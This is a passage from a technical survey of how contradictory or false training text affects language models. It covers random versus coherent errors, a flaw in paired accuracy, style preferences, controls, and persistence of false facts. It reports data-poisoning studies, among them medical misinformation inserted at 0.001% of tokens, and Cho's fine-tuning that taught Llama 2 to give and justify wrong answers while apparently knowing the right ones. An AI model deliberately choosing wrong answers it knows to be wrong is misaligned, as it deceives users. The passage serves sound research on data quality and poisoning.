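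The sum must include every false answer. If the experimenter left out 1942 in the example, the share for the frequency-matching model would be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333), or 0.6, and the model would wrongly appear to prefer the truth. It is also best to compare answers of equal length, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so tends to be lower for longer answers.

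### Random and coherent errors in mathematics

Krestnikov first published results based on paired accuracy, then repeated the main experiments with the corrected share. The corpus contained 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. A program wrote and checked a step-by-step solution to each. In the main version of the corpus, every problem appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one.

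In corpora with random errors, each wrong solution had its own mistake at some step. In corpora with coherent errors, all wrong solutions of one kind used the same false rule, such as always dropping a term when differentiating. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters from scratch on each corpus, usually four times per condition.

With random errors, the largest of these models had a paired accuracy of 87.4%, but its corrected share was only 59.0%. A control model of the same size, trained on correct solutions alone, had a share of 99.7%, so the measure can detect a model that has learned the right method. The 59.0% reflects a real but modest preference for the correct answer. A model that matches frequencies would have roughly the same share if its training data contained 1.4 correct solutions for every incorrect one, instead of one (59/41 = 1.44).

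When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the share for coherent errors was 47% to 49% across the four sizes. The models gave the false rule about as much probability as the true one. Paired accuracy and the corrected share should roughly agree here, because each correct solution has only one incorrect alternative.

The smaller models show how far the two measures can differ. Krestnikov reports the gap between them at each model size. Subtracting that gap from the paired accuracy in the original runs gives approximate shares for the first three rows.

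| Parameters | Paired accuracy, random errors | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65% | about 12% |
| 12 million | 75% | about 22% |
| 26 million | 81% | about 36% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% |

The three smaller models gave most of the probability to wrong answers, although every model appears to favour the truth in the middle column. They probably could not do the mathematics well enough, so they spread probability over the many plausible wrong answers. Krestnikov therefore considers the preference established at 86 million parameters, on two corpora, but not at smaller sizes. The second corpus was easier because each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution.

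Krestnikov also tried several random errors per problem. These results come from two runs of the 86-million-parameter model on a broader set of test problems, which is why the first row gives 56.3% rather than 59.0%.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Neutral value | Corrected share | Share with equal lengths | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 79.4% |
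| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% | 76.3% |

The correct answer stayed above its neutral value, and its advantage did not shrink as the number of wrong solutions grew. With four wrong solutions for each correct one, the model gave the correct answer as much weight as if it had appeared about 2.3 times instead of once, or 1.8 times with solutions of equal length. The model still put nearly two-thirds of its probability on wrong answers, which the paired accuracy of 76.3% does not show.

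A later, larger model, with about a billion parameters, was trained on a gigabyte of educational web text, 8% of it contradictory mathematics. Its paired accuracy was 76.8% with random errors and 46.7% with coherent ones, in a single run each. Krestnikov has since reproduced the contrast in models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters, though these were trained for only 0.44 of a full pass through their training text.

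### What the author withdrew

Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to finding a short code for it. One short rule describes thousands of correct solutions, but random errors each need their own description. A single false rule is as short as the true one, so compression favours neither. On this account, a model favours the truth only when the errors don't follow a compact, consistent rule.

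The strongest support came from corpora with several false rules. A program chose a wrong rule at random for each problem, so a model had to learn both the rules and which one applied to each problem. Paired accuracy was 46.6% with one false rule, 77.6% with two, and 88.3% with ten. The first version of the paper presented the jump between one rule and two as the point at which falsehood stops being compact.

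Frequency matching explains the same jump without the model having any preference for the truth. With one false rule, the correct and false solutions each have a probability of 0.5, so the model favors neither consistently. With two false rules, the correct solution still has 0.5 but each false one has 0.25, so a model that matched frequencies perfectly would have a paired accuracy of 100%. With ten, each false solution has 0.05. The current version of the paper therefore reports these experiments as negative controls and no longer presents them as evidence for compression.

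In another control, Krestnikov changed how the program chose the false rule so that a model could learn to predict which wrong rule would apply. If compactness matters, this should help the false rules compete. The correct answer's share did shift, but the corpora also differed in other ways, and Krestnikov could not identify the cause of a share below the neutral value. Krestnikov reports the shift as a measurement and compression as one interpretation of it.

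Other claims also weakened. The first version reported a correlation between paired accuracy and how much more a standard file compressor shrank the correct solutions than the incorrect ones. That correlation is now 0.67 over nine conditions, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the test, so it falls short of statistical significance.

The first version also claimed that models still preferred the truth when only 10% of solutions were correct, because paired accuracy was 67%. Krestnikov evaluated the models again and got 59.9%, but neither figure is evidence of a preference. A model that only matches frequencies, and spreads the other 90% evenly over 15 wrong answers, gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and each wrong answer 6%. It would favor the correct answer in every paired comparison, although 90% of its sampled answers would be wrong.

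The results for uneven mixtures of coherent errors still hold because each correct solution had only one false alternative. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs at 70% false solutions and 90% at 80%. As expected, the models favored the more frequent of two equally orderly rules. However, these percentages are shares of pairs, not the probability of the false answer. A model that gave the majority version a probability of 0.6 every time would prefer it in 100% of pairs.

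In one experiment, the solutions also included a check, such as substituting the answer back into the equation. The check always gave zero for a correct solution and left a different number for each false one. Adding it raised paired accuracy on coherent errors from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the 86-million-parameter one. A model that cannot calculate the leftover number must spread its probability over many possibilities, so it may give the false solution a lower probability than the correct one even if it treats the two rules alike. Krestnikov did not measure the corrected share in this experiment.

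### Generated answers need a clean baseline

Krestnikov also had the models write their own solutions to 500 problems, always choosing the most probable continuation, and checked the answers with a program. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The gap was about 10 percentage points at the smallest size and 17 at the largest.

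These figures don't show how much damage each kind of error does, because Krestnikov reports no generated-answer score for a model trained only on correct solutions. If such a model solved 53% of the problems, the random errors would have done almost no harm, but if it solved 90%, they would have done a great deal. Some failures clearly have another cause. The model trained with random errors solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems but none of the multi-step arithmetic, and Krestnikov attributes the zero to the difficulty of carrying digits exactly at this scale. A model of the same size trained only on correct solutions might well have failed on the arithmetic too.

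The gap does not show that models prefer the truth either. A model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each random error much less, so its most probable answer is correct. With coherent errors, the correct and false answers are equally probable, so the choice between them is close to chance. Choosing the most probable answer therefore favours models trained on random errors for the same reason that paired accuracy does.

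For a developer, though, the gap matters whatever its cause. Users mostly see the answers that a model gives high probability, and a wrong answer is more likely to be among them when the errors in the training text agree. In the earlier example, rewrites that all gave 1923 would be more likely to have this effect than rewrites that gave different wrong years.

### Swapped names in Wikipedia

Mathematics has unusually clear rules, so Krestnikov ran a similar test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. A program found the names, dates and numbers in them and replaced each with another of the same type. In the random version, "France" might become any other place each time it appeared. In the coherent version, the program made the same substitution throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov trained the models on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs,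 then tested them on 2,000 new pairs.

Paired accuracy was 70% to 72% with random substitutions and 46% to 49% with coherent ones, which seemed to reproduce the mathematics result on real text. The coherent figure is a fair measure because each original has one altered counterpart. The random figure cannot be interpreted, because a paragraph with random replacements could take an enormous number of forms, so a model that matched frequencies would score close to 100%.

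To calculate a corrected share, Krestnikov used paragraphs with a single name, for which a program could list every possible replacement, 2,764 on average. Even models trained only on the original paragraphs gave the correct name just 1.7% to 5.6% of the total probability, because the small probabilities of thousands of wrong names added up to more than that of the correct one. These models were a control that should have scored near 100%, so the test could not show whether models trained on altered text favored the correct name.

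The coherent substitutions allowed a better test because there was only one false name to count. Over eight models, the correct name's share averaged 52.4%, close to neutral. But only 25 test problems had two names of the same length, and even the controls trained on clean text reached only about 70%, because these small models had not learned the facts well. For ordinary prose, there is reasonable evidence that models don't favor the correct name over a coherent substitute, and so far no evidence on whether they favor it over random ones.

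### Style, spelling and trusted sources

Krestnikov's two versions of a solution looked alike on the surface. In a real corpus, correct and false statements often come from different kinds of documents, and a model can use that difference. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested how. They invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer, then made a second version of each person with different details. They wrote the two versions in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. Each version appeared in five differently worded biographies. They then trained Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, on all the biographies.

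Their preference score is the percentage of test statements for which the model gave the first version a higher probability than the second. This paired measure avoids the flaw described above because every person has exactly two versions, each appearing five times, so neither has to share its half of the probability with other versions. A model that went by frequency alone would give each version a probability of 0.5, and small random differences would favor each version about equally often. The neutral score is therefore 50%.

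| Comparison (first version against second) | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal text and correct spelling. Writing the test statements in the style of a novel made little difference, and the model still preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 64.8% of comparisons. The preference therefore doesn't come from a simple match between the styles of the test statement and the source.

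The effects are moderate and uneven. Birth dates account for much of the newspaper's advantage over the novel, with a score of 80.1%, compared with only 55.0% for employers. Without birth dates, the average falls from 63.9% to 59.9%. In the spelling comparison, leaving out birth dates lowers the average from 59.5% to 55.7%, and the well-spelled version scored 48.1% on major subjects, slightly worse than chance. That last result is compatible with no preference, because the margin of error would be about 3 points if each person supplied one comparison per detail. A score of 63.9% means that the model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of the comparisons, possibly by a small margin, not that it gave that version a probability of 0.639.

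The preference had the same direction in three other models, making two English and two Chinese models in all, but its size varied. Pythia-6.9B favored newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, compared with 57.2% for a Chinese model from DeepSeek. In the Pythia series, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that models had learned these preferences because formal documents agree more often with the rest of a corpus. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and opened biographies with attributions such as "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added more biographies that named no source, most of which agreed with the A newspapers. For the rest, the test group, they supplied only two conflicting biographies, one from an A newspaper and one from a B newspaper.

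When the extra biographies supported the two groups equally, the preference score for the test people stayed near 50%. When they supported A nine times out of ten, the score for A rose well above 50%. The model had learned from one set of people which newspapers other documents tended to confirm, and it favoured those newspapers for people about whom it had no such evidence. The effect grew over repeated passes through the data and levelled off at the tenth pass.

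It also worked with a less obvious cue. Both versions cited the same invented paper, and the citations differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

Where a text names its source seems to matter. Li and colleagues compared the internal activity of models that had read the source at the start of a biography with that of models that had read it at the end. Only those that read it first grouped newspapers by reliability. A source's name can help a model predict the facts only if it comes before them, like the guidebook's name in the earlier example.

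Li and colleagues also undid the learned preference for newspapers. When they added evidence that newspapers and novels were equally consistent with other documents, the score returned to about 50%. When the evidence favoured novels nine to one, the model came to prefer novels. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they show that agreement with other text can create or reverse a preference, but not that the original preference arose this way during pretraining.

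These results suggest that faithfully rewriting a doubtful web page to enlarge a corpus may do more harm than including the original page, though none of the experiments tested rewritten pages directly. If a forum post with poor spelling wrongly dates the bridge to 1923, a model may give the post less weight because of its appearance. A program that rewrites the post as a tidy textbook paragraph removes that signal and keeps the wrong year.

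### How often a fact appears

The experiments above fix the number of times each version appears. In real corpora this number varies widely, and it is one of the best predictors of whether a model knows a fact. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the documents that mentioned both the subject and the correct answer, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was weak early in training but had reached 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens.

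The count predicts whether the model knows an individual fact less well than this high correlation might suggest. The researchers also tested a simple rule, that the model knows a fact if the count exceeds some threshold. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and the rule was right for 82% of facts. But the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting that it knew every fact would have done almost as well. In French the best threshold was 19 documents, and the rule was right for only 64% of facts. The model knew many rare facts in French and other languages, mainly because it had learned them from English.

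Smaller models need more repetition to learn a fact. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 26% to 33% on facts whose two names appeared together in fewer than 1,024 sentences, and 79% to 89% on the rest. The larger models did better on the rarer facts but had no consistent advantage on the common ones.

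Frequency only partly explains which facts a model learns and retains. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. Over such an interval, the model forgot about 5% of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned about 8% of facts that had appeared ten times or fewer.

All three counts measure how often the subject appears with the right answer, but not how often it appears with a wrong one. If 500 documents correctly say the bridge opened in 1932 and another 2,000 say 1923, the count is 500, the same as if no document gave a wrong date. A page that says the bridge did not open in 1932 also adds to the count. These results therefore support only the conclusion that a model tends to know what it has read often. They cannot show whether it divides its probability between contradictory answers in proportion to how often each appears, because that requires counting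 both.

### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from invented facts and from models far smaller than those leading developers now train. Krestnikov's largest model has about 3 billion parameters, and the clearest measurements come from a model with 86 million. Li and colleagues worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model and added the contradictions only after pretraining.

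Pham and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about experiments that use invented facts. To find where a model resolves a conflict, they copied internal activity from the control model, which had seen only one version, into the model that had seen both, and counted how often this switched the answer. They tested invented people and real facts with altered versions. At the layer of GPT-2 XL that worked best for the invented people, copying switched 21% of answers about them but only 9% of answers about real subjects. Parts of the model that specialised in one of the competing facts were also much more common for invented people. Knowledge of a real subject is probably more connected to the other things the model has read, and harder to change by altering one component.

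Larger models can be more or less likely to learn the correct one of two contradictory statements. In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, only the largest of the four original model sizes preferred the correct answer, and larger models may be better at discounting errors that follow no consistent pattern. Larger Pythia models, however, had a stronger preference for newspaper style, which helps only as long as formal text is more accurate. Filling a corpus with polished but unreliable text may therefore harm a larger model more.

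The method of measurement carries over to other models and corpora better than the specific results do. The argument against paired accuracy is arithmetic and holds for a model of any size. A developer can also run the test on a new corpus before committing to it. The developer adds documents about 1,000 invented bridges, giving each bridge two opening years in equal numbers of documents, and trains a moderately sized model on the corpus. With one competing year per bridge, a preference score has a margin of error of about 3 points. If the developer then runs the planned rewriting program on only the documents with the false year, and keeps the number of documents equal, any rise in the false year's score comes from the rewriting rather than from repetition.

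## Measuring the harm from false statements in training text

If a model trained on a corpus with some false pages wrongly dates the Tarnwick Bridge to 1923, those pages may not be the cause. Models also make mistakes after training on accurate text, and further training of any kind can lower a model's scores on unrelated tests. To measure the harm from false statements, an experimenter has to subtract both effects.

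### Controls

Like the tests in the previous section, a test of harm needs a control model. The control should be a second copy of the starting model, trained on the same documents in the same order and with the same settings, but with the false statements corrected. The starting model with no further training is also worth testing, but it can't replace this control.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show why. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on text in which the capital of Spain is Beijing. A second copy trained on matching text with Madrid. They tested both on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. The starting model got 77.35% right, the copy trained on true text 73.28%, and the copy trained on false text 72.97%. The total change splits into two parts:

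false − start = (true − start) + (false − true)

−4.4 points = −4.1 points − 0.3 points

More than 90% of the apparent harm came from the extra training, probably because the model forgot some of what it knew. The remaining 0.3 points could be chance. The result was similar when the training text put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. That model scored 8.0 points below the starting model but only 0.2 below the copy trained on true text.

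Using the starting model as the only baseline can also hide harm. When Tian and Rizoiu put five worked examples in each prompt, the starting model and the copy trained on false text both scored 72.1%, but the copy trained on true text scored 73.2%.

Comparing one model trained on true text with one trained on false text is not enough to measure the harm, because training runs on the same documents can differ by chance. In three runs on the true text about capitals, MMLU accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 73.3%. In one of the three pairs, the model trained on false text scored 10.4 points higher than the one trained on true text. False statements such as "Beijing is the capital of Spain" are unlikely to improve general knowledge, so this gap probably reflects chance variation between runs.

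The experimenter should also test several corruption ratios (the share of training examples deliberately made false), because a single ratio can't show whether harm grows steadily or appears suddenly.

Finally, the tests should cover both the altered facts and the model's other knowledge, because either kind can miss harm that the other finds. After training on the false text about the spleen, the model preferred the wrong location in all 12 questions written to test that fact. But only six MMLU questions mention the spleen, and the model correctly answered the two about its location.

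### Errors after training on clean text

A model can state falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) links the rate of such errors to the number of facts that appear only once in that text.

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of when various bridges opened, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of their bridge. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, takes the share of items seen exactly once as the chance that the next item will be new. Here that share is 2,000/10,000, so about 20% of further statements would concern a bridge that the corpus never mentioned.

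A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things are true. For example, 70% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are true. A calibrated model that writes statements about bridges must therefore give about 20% of its probability to facts it has not seen. It has no way to work out the years for those bridges, and for each one there are many plausible wrong years and only one right one. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. Put roughly, the argument gives

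rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − calibration error.

The full formula has further terms, which *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treats as negligible for realistic amounts of data.

The argument applies to arbitrary facts, such as a bridge's opening year, which a model can learn only by reading them, but not to systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as the sum of two numbers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) sets out this distinction. A finished product could still avoid errors about obscure bridges by declining to answer, and Kalai and Vempala suggest consulting a database of facts when generating text.

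A model's wrong answer alone is not evidence that its training text contained false statements, especially when the question is about a rare fact, which even a model trained on clean text is likely to get wrong.

### False answers in fine-tuning

Cho (2024), in *Unveiling Imitation Learning*, measured the harm from fine-tuning models on data with different shares of false examples. Cho built the dataset, FACO ("Falsity-Controllable"), from about 20,000 questions in nine existing datasets on school science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote an explanation of the right answer and a misleading explanation of a wrong option that a program had picked at random. The programming tasks had no options, so the false answer was the solution to a different problem (the next section covers this kind of mismatch). Cho could then make any share of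 the examples false.

Cho fine-tuned two open models from 2023, Llama 1 and Llama 2, each with 13 billion parameters, and tested them on 16 benchmarks.

| Corruption ratio | Llama 1, average | Llama 2, average | Llama 1, MMLU | Llama 2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53.6% | 56.2% | 45.7% | 55.1% |
| 0% | 54.7% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 57.5% |
| 25% | 52.8% | 55.8% | 50.0% | 54.4% |
| 50% | 52.1% | 54.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% |
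| 75% | 50.1% | 51.1% | 39.4% | 49.3% |
| 100% | 48.0% | 45.7% | 26.5% | 19.7% |

Making a quarter of the examples false lowered Llama 2's scores by only 1.2 points on average. Raising the share of false examples from 75% to 100% lowered them by 5.4 points on average and by almost 30 on MMLU.

The way Cho chose the false answers may explain the late collapse. If a question has four options and the corruption ratio is c, the right option is the target in a share 1 − c of cases and each wrong option in c/3. The right option is therefore the most common target until c reaches 75%. In general, if errors are spread evenly over K false versions, the true version is the most common until the ratio reaches K/(K + 1). This calculation is only a guide here, because FACO's questions have different numbers of options and the MMLU questions were not in the training data. The models carried over to MMLU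 a general tendency to choose right or wrong options.

Llama 2's score of 19.7% is below the 25% expected from guessing. The gap is too large to be chance, because the standard error of a guesser's score on 14,042 questions is about 0.4 points. If the fine-tuning had erased the model's knowledge, the model would have scored about 25%. To score reliably lower, it must still have information about which option is right and use it to avoid that option. As a rough estimate, if it did this on a share k of the questions and guessed on the rest, then 0.25(1 − k) = 0.197, so k is about 21%.

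Cho describes this as learning to lie, but it can be described more simply as learning the rule "give a wrong answer and justify it" from thousands of examples that all followed it. When asked which planet humans live on, the fully corrupted Llama 2 chose the Sun and explained that the Sun gives the Earth heat and light. Llama 1's score of 26.5% is about chance, so it could reflect lost knowledge or a weaker version of the same rule.

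Scores on several benchmarks barely changed. As corruption rose from 0% to 100%, Llama 2's score fell from 78.4% to 77.8% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short description, and from 76.1% to 75.6% on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. These tests resemble ordinary text more than exam questions, so the model may not have applied the rule. But the score on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, also fell by only two points, even though FACO includes questions from the same dataset. The largest fall, from 68.9% to 15.5%, was on a small test about combining concepts. An average over 16 benchmarks therefore depends a lot on which ones the experimenter picks.

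Cho also retrained the fully corrupted Llama 2 on the clean version of the data. Its scores on most benchmarks recovered substantially, but it still did worse than a model trained only on clean data. Some of the shortfall may come from the extra training, so a model trained twice on the clean data would have been a better comparison.

### False documents in continued pretraining

*Layer of Truth* (2026) tested whether models learned the particular false answers in their training data, which FACO did not. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka paired well-known facts with plausible false versions, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France, and had each version written in the styles of news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic papers. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 of these facts.

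| Share of texts with the false version | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for ratios of 50% and above, but the detailed results support that figure only at 90% and 100%. Another 25% to 35% of answers were unclear, matching neither version. Without these unclear answers, the results are close to frequency matching. In the 3-billion-parameter model, at a ratio of 10%, 8% of answers were false and 64% correct, so 11% of the clear answers were false. At 50%, if about 30% of answers were unclear, between 39% and 47% of the clear ones were false. These facts had appeared many times in the models' pretraining text, yet this earlier knowledge gave the true version only a small advantage.

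Answers often changed suddenly after a long period of stability. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, so a developer who tests only at an early checkpoint could miss it. Not all of the old knowledge disappeared. The researchers could restore some of the correct answers by copying internal activity from a clean model into a single layer near the end of the corrupted one.

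The evidence of wider damage is weaker. Churina and colleagues conclude that false text severely harmed commonsense reasoning, but their 3-billion-parameter model lost about as much when trained on clean texts. It scored 0.529 on HellaSwag before training. After training on partly or wholly false texts, it averaged 0.367 to 0.408 across checkpoints, a loss of 0.12 to 0.16. A copy trained on clean texts declined more gradually but had lost 0.15 to 0.17 by its later checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, 0.21 to 0.27, but has no clean copy for comparison. Its average score was also higher with 100% false texts than with 10%, the opposite of what we would expect if the falsehoods had caused the loss.

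Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false capital cities and compared each with a copy trained on the true ones. When they added 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct questions. The corpus for the two smallest models also contained 465 true statements about each country, so 68% of the statements were false. When they added 500 false statements instead, 52% of the statements were false, and these two models preferred the false capital for only 18 of 33 facts. Again, the models tended to prefer the capital that most of the statements gave.

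Another experiment tested whether models used the false facts in a task. In this game, a program lays out eight cards with city names and asks the model seven yes-or-no questions about a country, such as whether its capital is one of four listed cities. The program then picks the card that best fits the answers. The game tolerates one wrong answer, so a false belief changes the choice only if it affects several answers.

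Models trained on false text picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their partners, even though they almost always preferred it when asked directly. But their accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because mixing answers that fit the true capital with answers that fit the false one often led to a third city. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, while its picks of the false capital rose from 3.1% to 13.4%.

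A correct direct answer did not rule out harm either, because false text can weaken a model's preference for the true answer without reversing it. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 facts when asked directly. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

### A test that could not detect false facts

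An older experiment seems to show that false text does no harm. In *Bag of Lies*, Gevers and Daelemans (2024) used BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in hidden words. Its training data predates COVID-19, so they could control what it learned about the disease. They had GPT-4 write a faithful paraphrase and a false version of each text in a set drawn from academic papers on COVID-19. They continued BERT's pretraining on one kind of text, then fine-tuned it to judge whether evidence supports or refutes a claim about COVID-19. The scores are F1, averaged over several runs, for the smaller and larger versions of BERT.

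| Text for continued pretraining (10,000 texts) | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 61.8 | 65.6 |
| Original academic texts | 60.7 | 66.3 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4 | 64.3 | 65.6 |
| False versions by GPT-4 | 63.9 | 66.0 |
| False versions with the words shuffled | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| Reddit comments | 64.6 | 65.5 |

Training on the false versions improved BERT-base by 2.1 points over the baseline, while training on the true originals did not help. The fair comparison is between the false versions and the paraphrases, since GPT-4 wrote both. They differed by 0.4 points, much less than the variation of about 3 points between runs. For BERT-large, none of the differences was significant.

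Gevers and Daelemans conclude that continued pretraining is robust against misinformation. They suggest that AI-written text helped because its style is more standard than that of academic papers. But text with its words in random order helped BERT-base as much as readable text did, and such text can hardly teach a model facts about a disease. The gain therefore probably came from vocabulary and other features that true, false and scrambled texts share. Since accurate facts did not improve the score, there is little reason to expect false ones to lower it. Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge that the models may not have retained the information in the texts, and they did not test BERT on any of the altered claims.

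### How long false facts last

Developers often continue training a model after its training text has included something false, so it matters whether the effect fades. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted five absurd claims while fine-tuning Google's PaLM-8B. One was that mammals came from Uranus 79 million years ago. The researchers worded each claim 200 ways and measured whether the model could still predict the claim's unusual words after the insertions stopped.

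The model could still recall the claims 10,000 training steps later. Ten insertions were enough for it to recall some of the unusual words at that point. When the researchers instead inserted one copy every 1,200 steps, recall was perfect. The model forgot ordinary sentences with the same unusual words, and scrambled versions of the claims, faster than the claims themselves. The false claims also affected its answers to unrelated questions. After training on the claim about mammals from Uranus, it used the number 79 when asked how fast mammals run.

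These results may overstate how long a typical error lasts. In most experiments, the model trained on only two examples at a time, so each inserted claim was half of the training data for that step. A wrong opening year for an obscure bridge also contradicts little that the model has already learned, so it resembles the ordinary sentences more than it resembles a claim about Uranus.

Tian and Rizoiu found that false capitals did not fade when they continued training on text about other countries. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the number of false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers to direct questions, but not always the ability to use them. In one experiment, false statements had replaced all the true ones in the corpus. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but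 chose the right card in only 10.8% of games, no better than chance. A copy that received the same correction but had never seen the false statements chose correctly in 88.4%. When the true statements had stayed in the corpus beside the false ones, the corrected model got 82.7% of games right. The comparison with the copy that never saw false statements is stronger evidence of lasting damage than Cho's retraining experiment, because both models went through the same extra training, but it comes from one small model and three runs.

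### Very small shares of false text

In the best-known study of small amounts of false training text, *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a pretraining corpus with medical misinformation. Clinicians who reviewed passages without knowing which model had written them found that the resulting models were more likely to write harmful medical content. These models did as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on the clean corpus.

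The 0.001% is a share of the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with medicine, so false statements can make up a much larger share of the text on a medical topic. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If the corpus also contained 19 million accurate tokens on the same medical topic, 5% of its text on that topic would be false. That is not far from the lowest ratio that Churina and colleagues tested, at which some answers had already changed.

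A case study by Tian and Rizoiu shows the same effect of concentration. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, 183 people in New South Wales faced some kind of legal action, and police charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose, but Facebook posts said that police had arrested 183 people for arson. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on text in which the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. After this training, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183.

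The researchers varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to see which caused the false answers. Passages that mentioned arson arrests led to false assertions in 58% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, while passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges accurately led to none. A developer who only searched the model's answers for the wrong number, 183, would miss most of the false answers.

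### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies that give enough detail. Unless otherwise noted, the last column shows the difference from a model trained on true text.

| Study | Training stage | False versions of a fact | Share false | Effect on altered facts | Effect on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | Fine-tuning | Random wrong options | 25%; 100% | Not tested | −1.2; −11.3 points on average (Llama 2) |
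| Churina and colleagues | Continued pretraining | One | 10%; 50%; 90–100% | 5–9%; 27–33%; over 55% of answers false | Similar final loss on HellaSwag (3-billion model) |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Continued pretraining | One | 52%; 68% of statements about the fact | False capital preferred for 55%; 100% of facts (two smallest models) | −0.3 points on MMLU (Qwen3.5-9B, in a separate experiment) |
| Gevers and Daelemans | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | Different in each text | 100% | Not tested | No clear difference from paraphrases |

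Much of the disagreement comes from whether the errors are consistent. Churina and colleagues and Tian and Rizoiu used a single false version of each fact (K = 1), so the true version stops being the most common at 50%. Their models' answers changed around that point. Cho's wrong answers were spread over several options, which puts the threshold for a four-option question at 75%, and scores held up fairly well until then. Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, described in the previous section, showed the same contrast between random and coherent errors in models trained from scratch. At a ratio of 100%, every answer in Cho's data was wrong, so the errors were coherent in that respect and the model could learn the pattern.

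The kind of harm differed by training stage. False documents in continued pretraining mostly taught models particular false facts, and wider benchmark scores fell about as much after training on true text. Cho's fine-tuning examples instead taught models a habit of choosing wrong options, which can affect subjects that the training data never mentions. This may be why a few thousand false fine-tuning examples lowered MMLU scores more than false documents in continued pretraining did. Cho's models were also older and the corruption more extreme, so the studies don't isolate the effect of the training stage.

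## Measuring the harm when a text and its label disagree

Many training examples pair a text with a label, summary or list of facts. In supervised learning, the model reads one half of the pair and learns to write the other. False documents do harm through what they state about the world, as the previous section described. A pair can do harm even if both halves are true, because the model is learning how one half follows from the other.

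In generated pairs, the text and label often disagree because the text contains information missing from the label. In the earlier example, a model adds an engineer to a paragraph about the Tarnwick Bridge, which makes the table row it worked from an incomplete label, whether or not the engineer existed. A label can also include something its text doesn't support. For example, a summary may give a year that the article never mentions, and some answers in Cho's false instruction data were solutions to a different problem from the one in the question.

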